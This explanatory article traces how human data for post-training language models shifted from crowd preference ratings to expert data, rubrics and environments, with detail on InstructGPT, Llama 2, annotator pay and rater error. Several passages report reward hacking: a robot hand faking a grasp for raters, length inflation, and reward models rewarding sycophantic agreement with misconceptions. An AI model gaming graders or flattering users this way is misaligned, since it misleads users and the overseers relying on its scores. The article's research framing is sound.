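# How the human data used to train frontier AI models changed, 2023 to 2025: from crowd ratings to expert data to rubrics and environments

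## The kinds of data used to train a model after pretraining

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the model practices predicting a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and a training procedure improves its predictions by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the result to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature" in its *Notice On Model Training* (2024). Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, refuses some requests, writes working code and operates other software.

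AI companies pay people to create much of the data used in post-training. Between 2023 and 2025, the main form of this human data shifted from crowd workers' ratings of chatbot answers to problems and judgements from programmers, doctors and other specialists, and then to scoring rubrics and simulated workplaces that let software grade a model's attempts.

Human data is used to train a model in one of two ways. The first is imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. A person writes an ideal answer, known as a demonstration, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that text, word by word. It works much like pretraining, but on a small, carefully chosen set of documents.

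The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task instead of copying text. A grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever the better attempts did. If a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, training strengthens the patterns behind the two successes relative to those behind the six failures. The share of successes, here 25%, is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0% or 100%, every attempt has the same score, so the model learns nothing under common algorithms, which rely on differences between scores, as Barber and Denain explain in a survey of the industry for the research group Epoch AI.

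### One request in six forms

Suppose a user writes that a neighbour is lying on the floor, unresponsive, and asks what to do. A developer could build each of the six kinds of post-training data around this request, though one kind suits it poorly. The rubric below comes from a published benchmark, and the other five examples are hypothetical.

A demonstration is a reply that a contractor writes to show the model how it should answer, such as instructions to call an ambulance, check for breathing, start chest compressions if there is none, and send someone for a defibrillator. The model learns to produce similar replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, starting with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained the model on the full set 16 times. After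 one pass the model was overfitting, meaning that it fit those particular answers at the expense of predicting new ones, but further passes still improved how people rated its replies. A developer can also reuse demonstrations to train its next model, because they don't depend on the model that first learned from them.

A preference rating requires less effort from the worker, because the model writes the two replies being compared. One starts with calling an ambulance and doing compressions, while the other starts with possible causes of fainting and mentions the ambulance only in its last line. The worker marks the first as better. That choice is used to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any reply. Training pushes its score for the preferred reply above its score for the other. The reward model then grades replies during reinforcement learning.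 The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Workers on InstructGPT ranked between four and nine replies at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they processed each prompt's pairs as one unit. Once trained, the reward model could score any number of new replies, and OpenAI used it on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Ratings do become outdated, however, because they concern the replies of a particular model. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which workers compare replies from the current best model and the developer trains a new reward model on the results.

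A worked answer has the same form as a demonstration, but an expert writes it. An emergency physician might add that occasional gasps do not count as normal breathing, which a layperson could get wrong, and explain the order of the steps. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes contractors who supply full solutions with explanations, design tasks and specify how to score them. The developer can train the model to imitate the whole text over several passes. If the answer ends in a definite conclusion, the developer can also use that conclusion as an answer key and let the model attempt the problem itself.

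The last option is a problem with a checkable answer, which the neighbour request barely fits. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether a number matches or code passes its tests. No such check can separate all the good replies to "what should I do?" from the bad ones. The developer could ask a narrower question, such as how many chest compressions a minute an adult needs, and a program could check the answer against the 100 to 120 given in resuscitation guidelines. But a model that gets the number right every time may still put the instruction to call an ambulance too far down its reply. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built from ratings apply to almost anything but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. Mathematics and programming meet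 that condition far more often than first aid does.

Someone writes the question and answer key for a checkable problem once, and the model can then try it dozens of times. The model receives only a score for each attempt, often just pass or fail. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A problem stops being useful as the model gets better at solving it. By one account in the same article, a developer might discard a task once its pass rate reached about 70% and move on to harder ones.

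A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for one task, which makes it possible to score automatically how well a reply meets the whole request. *Feeding the machine* (2025), an investigation by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field for The Verge, gives an example from OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench. A reply to a question about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit if it advises checking for a pulse, finding a defibrillator and performing CPR, and it is also scored on 16 other criteria. Because benchmarks are for testing models, the example illustrates a rubric but doesn't prove what OpenAI trains on. Rubric writers told the two reporters that refining a single rubric often takes ten hours or more.

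In training, an AI judge, a language model that grades, compares each attempt with the criteria, and the points add up to the score the model receives. The smallest criteria are yes-or-no questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls these atomic because the judge decides only whether the reply does something, not how well. The method's drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that it depends strongly on the quality of the judge. A developer can reuse a rubric as long as attempts still differ in score, unless the model starts reward hacking, which means gaining points without giving better advice, for instance by reciting every first-aid step whether or not it applies.

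The last version places the model in a simulated emergency-dispatch program. Simulators like this already exist for training people. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes one with 57 types of incident and 100 combinations of caller traits, in which a language model plays the caller and software checks the trainee against the agency's protocol. If a second language model takes the trainee's place, the simulator becomes an environment, meaning the software, files and tools in which a model acts. A frightened caller now reports the neighbour's collapse, and the model has to get an address, enter it correctly, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions.

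Engineers would build the program, and experienced dispatchers would help write the tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a grader. One grader might look up the address in the dispatch log and apply a rubric to the transcript. The model receives the result of each action as it works and a score at the end. The environment can be used for much longer than any task in it. Barber and Denain say that simulated office software can support hundreds of tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories buy copies of websites once and reuse them for later models. Successful attempts can also be used as demonstrations for another round of imitation.

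### The stages and their dates

| Kind of data | Approximate period | Typical maker | Product | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | From 2022 | Contractors | Ideal answers | None; the model imitates |
| Preference ratings | Leading in 2022–2023 | Crowd workers and contractors | Choices between model answers | Reward model |
| Expert data | Growing from early 2024 | Programmers, doctors, lawyers | Worked answers, problems, ratings | None, reward model or answer key |
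| Checkable problems | From late 2024 | Specialists, or software that mines existing problems | Problem with an answer or test | Automatic check |
| Rubrics | Spreading in 2025 | Professionals in the field | Weighted criteria for one task | AI judge |
| Environments | Spreading in 2025 | Software engineers with specialists | Simulated software and tasks | Test, answer key or AI judge |

The dates of these stages are approximate. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) dates both fine-tuning on demonstrations and RLHF to about 2022, and says verifiable rewards joined them as a major stage only in 2025. Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* gives the same years for RLHF and verifiable rewards, but the techniques it lists for 2023 and 2024 have little to do with who made the data. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, dates the shift towards environments to 2024 in its profile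 of the data supplier Surge AI, although it reports that Surge had set up an internal organisation to build them only by September 2025. The date for the start of the expert stage is based partly on a single order from early 2024, when the supplier Scale AI asked Mercor, then a young recruiting company, for 1,200 software engineers.

The stages also overlap, and a newer kind of data usually adds to the older ones rather than replacing them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) that environments were what mattered in the era of reinforcement learning, but that internet text and written conversations were not going away. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told Dzieza and Field that the forms of training were "almost complementary to each other". Chen has an interest in saying so because he sells several of them, but the reporters also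 found that laboratories were still buying the older types.

### Three meanings of "dominant"

The "dominant" kind of data can mean the kind that the most money is spent on, the kind that uses the most computing power in training, or the kind that accounts for most of the capability a model gains. These may be different kinds of data.

Dzieza and Field found no good statistics on spending, only rough estimates from investors and insiders that laboratories would spend more than $10 billion on data in 2025. Training on the ratings of 2022 and 2023 used only a small share of the computing power. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing the models of 2020 to 2023 as internet text "with a tiny bit of other training on top". Reinforcement learning later took a larger share, but how much larger varied between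 laboratories. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel estimated that the Chinese laboratory Qwen was using only about 5% as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google had probably used a smaller proportion than that for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch.

The same two analysts argue that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains in capability therefore came from post-training alone. Even if they are right, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from more tasks and how much from more computing power, since OpenAI was adding both during that time.

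The measures can diverge widely for environments. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to The Information, a technology news site. Barber and Denain compare that with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The figures are for different companies, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that environments could be the largest item in a laboratory's data budget and still cost a small fraction of what it spends on computing.

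### What kinds of evidence exist

No major laboratory publishes the proportions of its data mix, so the history has to come from several partial sources. Research papers give the most exact figures. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, reported how many people they hired, how many prompts they used and how they used those prompts in training. But a paper documents one model or experiment, and it does not show that the company's current products use the same method.

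Companies' own disclosures cover current products but give much less detail. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the document that accompanied Claude 4, which lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of a "proprietary mix". The quoted passage gives no breakdown. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure, including where new human-made data came from and what instructions the workers had. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may come from new questions and new companies in the 2025 index. Training data was among the subjects on which developers disclosed least.

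European law now requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but explicitly does not require the exact composition of the data. Data that people label or generate for reinforcement learning falls under "other sources", where a narrative description is enough. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Dublin research group AIAL found 39 summaries and believed about 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It judged that the published summaries generally lacked detail. According to AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* assessment, Anthropic's summary names only one individual dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

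Most of the figures on prices and demand come from suppliers, investors and analysts. Many of them profit from the trade, and they do not always know how customers use what they buy. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for a model to imitate, the founder said this would be "pretty hard to answer".

Some evidence comes from workers and, occasionally, from leaked documents. Longreads (2026) excerpts a screenwriter's account of typing rubrics into a shared database, and of being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by Surge, of websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers. The spreadsheet was in an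 open Google Drive folder until Business Insider flagged it. It is good evidence of the instructions workers received, but it doesn't show how much of Claude's training drew on their work.

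## How crowd-worker ratings trained the chatbots of 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, owed much of its conversational manner to contractors who read several replies to the same prompt and picked the better ones. The method began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach the robots skills like a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a scoring formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach the backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with summaries of Reddit posts, and OpenAI then adapted their procedure for InstructGPT, which had to handle almost any written request.

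### From choices to scores

RLHF for language models normally starts with a model already trained on demonstrations. The model writes several replies to one prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A worker reads the replies and chooses the best one.

A choice shows only that one reply beat another, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for a single reply. To get from one to the other, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from pairwise contests. It gives reply A a score *a* and reply B a score *b*, and puts the probability that a person prefers A at

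P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

where e is about 2.718. Mathematicians call this the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose that, partway through its training, the reward model scores the two replies about the unresponsive neighbour, giving 1.5 to the one that starts with the ambulance and 0.5 to the one that starts with possible causes. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts a 73% chance that the worker will prefer the ambulance reply. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the worker's actual choice. If the worker picks the ambulance reply, the error is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the worker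 picks the other one, the error is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the model's weights change more. After the expected choice, a small adjustment might move the scores to 1.6 and 0.4, which raises the predicted chance to 77%. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns which features workers tend to prefer, and it can then score replies that nobody has rated.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. A reply with a positive score is therefore better than the average demonstration, by the reward model's estimate. Workers also make mistakes, even when one option is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

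### Training the chatbot and limiting its drift

Next, the chatbot answers a new set of prompts and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No worker has to read these answers. InstructGPT generated about 256,000 of them, roughly eight for each prompt in this stage.

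A reward model is reliable only on replies similar to those it learned from. If training pushes the chatbot far enough away from them, it may come across strange replies that score highly and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, known as the KL penalty after the mathematicians Kullback and Leibler, for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × ln(*p* / *q*)

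Here *p* is the probability that the chatbot now gives to the reply, *q* is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT. Suppose a reply is 100 tokens long, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the chatbot has become twice as likely to produce each token. The ratio of *p* to *q* is then 2 to the power of 100, its natural logarithm is about 69, and multiplying that by 0.02 gives a penalty of about 1.4. The penalty reduces a score of 2.0 to 0.6, which is less than the score of a reply that earns 1.5 and is no more likely than before. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty discourages the model from settling on a single way of answering.

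The penalty didn't prevent every side effect. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3, the model it started from, on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues tried a larger penalty, but this significantly lowered the scores from the reward model and still did not fully restore the lost abilities. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training worked better, although InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests.

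### InstructGPT and its forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. They were a small team that OpenAI tested and coached, not the anonymous workforce that "crowd worker" may suggest. In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked replies and wrote answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI gave the people it chose detailed instructions and a shared chat room where they could ask the researchers questions.

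Nineteen of the workers answered a voluntary survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. A similar share agreed that the pay was fair, although they were answering the company that had hired them, and about half the team did not respond.

The instructions asked for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and these aims can conflict. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. For borderline cases in that evaluation, they had to ask which reply they would "rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help" them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model reflected the preferences of these contractors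 and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, rather than human values in general.

The contractors wrote most of the roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts, partly because GPT-3 customers seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The rankings covered 33,207 prompts, and four-fifths of them came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The prompts for reinforcement learning all came from customers. Nearly half of the customers' requests were to generate text, such as a story, and under 3% were questions about a supplied passage.

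OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes. Contractors preferred replies from the smallest, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those from the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no post-training. When both models had 175 billion weights, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when OpenAI put sample answers in GPT-3's prompt. The largest InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size post-trained only on demonstrations, which is the paper's best measure of what the rankings added.

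The contractors who supplied the training data also served as judges, so they may have favoured InstructGPT because it was trained to match their own preferences. To check, OpenAI hired new judges who had produced none of the data, and these judges preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, they came from the same suppliers, so the check provides little evidence of how other groups would have judged.

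Much of the improvement probably came from getting a model to attempt the request at all, so the result does not mean that the small model had more knowledge than the large one. Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT started telling the story. Teaching a model to attempt requests took relatively little computing power, as the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the amount used to pretrain GPT-3.

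### Llama 2 and the weekly batches

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published sixteen months after the InstructGPT paper, describes how Meta used the same method on a much larger scale to build a family of chatbots whose weights it released to the public. Meta began with demonstrations and found that quality mattered more than quantity. Results improved when it set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used a smaller number that its suppliers' workers had written. OpenAI had seen something similar when it trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks. The resulting models lost most comparisons with the one trained on its contractors' demonstrations.

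Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its researchers had compared human-written answers with the trained model's answers on 180 examples, and were surprised that the model's were "often competitive". The check was small and informal, and Touvron and colleagues don't report a score for it. But it suggested that more handwritten answers would add little, and the researchers moved more of the annotation effort to comparisons.

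Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons and supplemented them with Anthropic's public datasets of the same kind, which had about 166,000. A worker wrote a prompt, read two replies from different versions of the model, picked one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta used these labels to train its reward models to score the two replies further apart when the preference was strong. It collected ratings of helpfulness and safety separately and trained a reward model for each, since the safest reply to a dangerous request may be the least helpful.

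Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta added workers and they became faster. It asked the workers for fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones later.

Touvron and colleagues collected the comparisons in rounds because the chatbot kept changing. A reward model learns to tell apart the replies it has seen, but after a round of training, the chatbot stops making some of its old mistakes and writes replies unlike any in the earlier comparisons. They warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" at this point. Before each new round, they therefore had workers compare replies from the latest chatbot, added the results to the older data, and retrained the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had run into the same problem with their robots and games, where collecting feedback throughout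 training stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in its learned reward.

The older ratings still had some value. Meta kept even the public comparisons in its training data, saw no harm from them, and thought they might help prevent reward hacking. But the reward model could not learn from old ratings what the newest replies looked like, so people had to rate more replies each time the chatbot improved.

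Meta trained five successive versions in this way, most of them without PPO. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the chatbot learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. In effect, the ratings selected new demonstrations from the model's own answers. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, apparently because it had learned only from the answers of the version just before it. Meta responded by including the best answers from all earlier versions.

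In a test on about 4,000 prompts, human judges preferred the largest Llama 2 chatbot to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called it a tie 31.5% of the time, which makes the two roughly equal. The prompts included no programming or reasoning problems. Llama 2 might have done worse on those, because before post-training it was well behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a standard programming test. The reward models' accuracy was still rising with each batch of comparisons when collection ended, so Meta had reason to expect buying more would help.

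### Why choosing is easier than writing

Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. For example, a person can see whether a robot with an inhuman body has landed a backflip, even though they could not show it how to do one.

People can usually write example answers for a chatbot to imitate, but workers write in very different ways, and some of their answers are poor. Imitation makes all the examples more likely, so the model learns to reproduce the poor ones too. The skill of the best writers also limits how good the model's answers can become. Touvron and colleagues argue that workers differ less when they compare two answers than when they write their own, and that a reward model soon learns to give the worst answers low scores. If the chatbot produces an answer better than any worker would have written,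 a worker can still pick it, and training can then make such answers more common.

The Reddit experiment supports this argument. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on comparisons, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written originals 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the originals, 43% of the time. The originals were a modest standard, since Reddit users had written them quickly under their own posts, and the models trained on comparisons gained a few points by writing longer summaries. But after the researchers adjusted for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger model trained on comparisons about 65% of the time.

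Comparisons were also cheap. In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2023) reported that basic comparisons sold for about $1 each, while a specialised written example could cost hundreds of dollars. At $1 each, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $1.4 million. They probably cost more, because Meta's workers held conversations of several turns.

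Comparisons let developers use the same workers to keep improving a chatbot that already wrote about as well as they did, as long as the workers could tell which of two replies was better. With demonstrations, developers would have had to find better writers. Raters' judgment failed in an early project by OpenAI and DeepMind. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the raters as if it had succeeded. By 2023 the OpenAI researcher John Schulman was saying of chatbots that "it's getting really hard for labelers to keep up with the models".

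### The work and its pay

Scale AI supplied much of the rating work, and the newer Surge AI became the other major provider, according to *Feeding the machine*. Scale ran its part through Remotasks, a website that didn't mention its parent company. Dzieza interviewed more than two dozen annotators in the first half of 2023, including a woman in Texas he calls Anna. She was one of 1,500 people in a chat room for a project code-named Dolphin, and later learned she was training Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind.

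Anna talked to DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow all day for about $14 an hour, plus bonuses for high productivity. She kept two pages of notes on things to ask it. For each prompt she received two replies, picked one and explained her choice, even when both were "absolutely, ridiculously wrong". When neither was good, she could write her own, which she did about half the time. One job could therefore produce both a preference rating and a demonstration. She had to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness while checking that the chatbot didn't give medical or financial advice or present itself as human. DeepMind's researchers found these judgements hard too, and met weekly to rate examples themselves and discuss the doubtful ones.

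Getting such work could take several stages. Meta gave applicants for annotation work on Llama 2 four tests. One was a 50-minute exam in grammar, reading and writing. In another, they graded and ranked answers so that Meta could check their judgments against those of its own staff. On Remotasks, workers had to complete unpaid courses before they could see a paying task. Dzieza took one for a project labelling clothes in photographs, and the instructions ran to 43 pages. Chatbot raters had different rules, but they too might spend hours reading and training for a project that ended after a dozen tasks.

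Pay depended heavily on where a worker lived. Remotasks generally paid $10 to $25 an hour in the United States. Annotators in Kenya said it had paid $5 to $10 an hour when it arrived there, but only $1 to $3 by early 2023. A Kenyan student whom Dzieza calls Victor earned about $3 an hour for work that was probably on ChatGPT, because his instructions nearly matched OpenAI's. Scale said its economists considered skills and the local cost of living when setting rates. People on several websites that appeared to belong to Surge earned $15 to $30 an hour, and Surge also paid them for training. These figures come from a small number of interviews and job listings. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic would not tell Dzieza how many annotators they used or what they paid them.

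The work was also irregular. Victor woke every three hours at night to check for new tasks, because they appeared without warning and other workers would take them. Some Kenyans disguised their location to get the rates paid in other countries, at the risk of losing their accounts. One of them ran several accounts in different countries and used ChatGPT to complete $10 tasks in minutes. When Dzieza spoke to him, he was using it to rate another chatbot's replies against seven criteria, and the supplier was rating his work as high quality.

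## Why ratings grew noisy as models improved

A rating can be wrong because one worker slipped, or because most workers would make the same mistake. Random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking on the wrong reply, are equally likely to favor either reply, so they average out as a developer collects more ratings. Shared bias remains: if most workers take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, more ratings will only measure that tendency more precisely. Both problems got worse as chatbots improved, because the two replies in a pair became closer in quality and their mistakes became harder to see.

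### What disagreement costs

Developers can estimate random error from how often raters disagree. Suppose one of two replies really is better, and two raters each have a probability *q* of picking it. If they judge independently, they agree when both are right, which has probability *q*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *q*)². Their agreement rate is therefore

A = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

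which rearranges to

(2*q* − 1)² = 2A − 1

If raters agree 73% of the time, a developer can infer that each one is right about 84% of the time without knowing the right answers.

Now suppose the developer is testing a new chatbot whose replies are better than the old one's on 55% of prompts. Raters who made no mistakes would prefer the new chatbot 55% of the time, 5 points above an even split. Raters who are right 84% of the time would sometimes pick the worse reply, so the new chatbot would win only 53.4% of comparisons and its lead would shrink to 3.4 points. In general, random error multiplies the lead by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the chance that a rater is right. Chance variation in the result falls only with the square root of the number of ratings, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many. The number of ratings needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(2*q* − 1)², which equals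 1/(2A − 1), where A is the chance that two raters agree.

The table shows how many ratings it takes for the lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

| Agreement between raters | How often each rater is right | Measured win rate | Ratings needed | Multiple of the error-free number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 55.0% | 400 | 1 |
| 73% | 84% | 53.4% | 870 | 2.2 |
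| 63% | 75% | 52.5% | 1,540 | 3.8 |
| 55% | 66% | 51.6% | 4,000 | 10 |

This calculation holds only if every pair has a right answer, raters err independently, and all raters and pairs are alike. Real pairs differ a good deal, so an agreement rate of 73% could come from raters who agree 96% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the other half. The developer would then learn nothing from the second half, however many ratings it bought. Shared mistakes also distort the estimate, because when two raters believe the same false claim, the formula counts their agreement as accuracy.

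Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that the new judges hired to check the results agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time, on roughly 320 comparisons. Anthropic had let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and the researchers suspected that these comparisons were unusually difficult.

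The 63% is how often researchers and workers agreed, so it fits the formula only if both groups were equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the workers were right only 63% of the time, and the developer would need about 15 times as many ratings as with perfect raters, instead of 3.8 times. The 55% row in the table is hypothetical.

Developers could afford multiples of two to four because basic comparisons were cheap. They could also pay several people to judge the same pair. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three workers on pairs of summaries, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If workers and researchers were equally accurate and erred independently, the vote should have raised it to 78%. The observed 77% is close enough to suggest that much of the workers' error was random, though this check cannot detect a bias that workers and researchers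 shared.

### Better replies are harder to rank

The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers appeared a month apart and used different workers, prompts and instructions, so the gap between 73% and 63% doesn't show a decline over time. Differences within a single study are more useful. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing the human-written original with a summary from a model trained only on demonstrations. They agreed only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning. According to the formula, the harder comparisons need twice as many ratings.

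A developer improving a good chatbot mostly needs the harder comparisons, since both replies usually come from recent versions of the same model. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models also became less accurate on pairs where both replies scored high. They gave three possible reasons: telling sophisticated replies apart takes more ability, the training data contained few such replies, and two good replies tend to be similar in quality. They expected diminishing returns from further RLHF once a chatbot scored well enough.

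Individual ratings were still noisy in 2025. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 replies, with about five assessments per reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, a worker's agreement with the average of the other workers was 0.32, while the agreement of OpenAI's o3 model with the workers' average was 0.58. When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3, perhaps because the workers had little time or knowledge of the subject.

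### Confidence, length and flattery

Anthropic told its crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Checking a link or a fact takes more effort than noticing that a reply is fluent and confidently worded.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how a confident tone affects the factual errors that crowd workers report. The researchers gave five chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowd workers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google where necessary. They then checked 300 examples themselves. In the authoritative answers, the workers reported factual errors 2.2% of the time, about a tenth of the researchers' rate of 24.6%. In the cautious answers, the workers reported them 7.1% of the time, more than half the researchers' rate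 of 12.5%.

These rates are rough because the 300 examples covered five styles of answer, about 60 each, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. But the gap is large, and a separate experiment in the same paper supports the finding. When workers gave answers an overall score, a factual error lowered it much less than a refusal to answer did.

Raters also tend to favour longer answers, and training can magnify even a slight preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a public set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the human choice 55.7% of the time, not much better than chance. Yet when a reward model was trained on these comparisons, its scores correlated strongly with length (0.72). When the researchers trained a chatbot to maximise those scores, its average answer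 grew from 100 tokens to 230. Among answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on length. The resulting chatbot beat the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF, though AI judges made these comparisons and may also favour long answers. Length did not fully explain the gains. The starting model's longest answer out of eight was longer than the length-trained chatbot's answers but did worse. On a second dataset, which used votes from a technical question-and-answer site, more than half of the gain in reward was unrelated to length.

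Raters can also reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They then fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict which reply the raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

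The same researchers built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing reply, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the most persuasive of 4,096, so the test shows that very persuasive replies could mislead raters, but it shows less about how often this happened in ordinary training.

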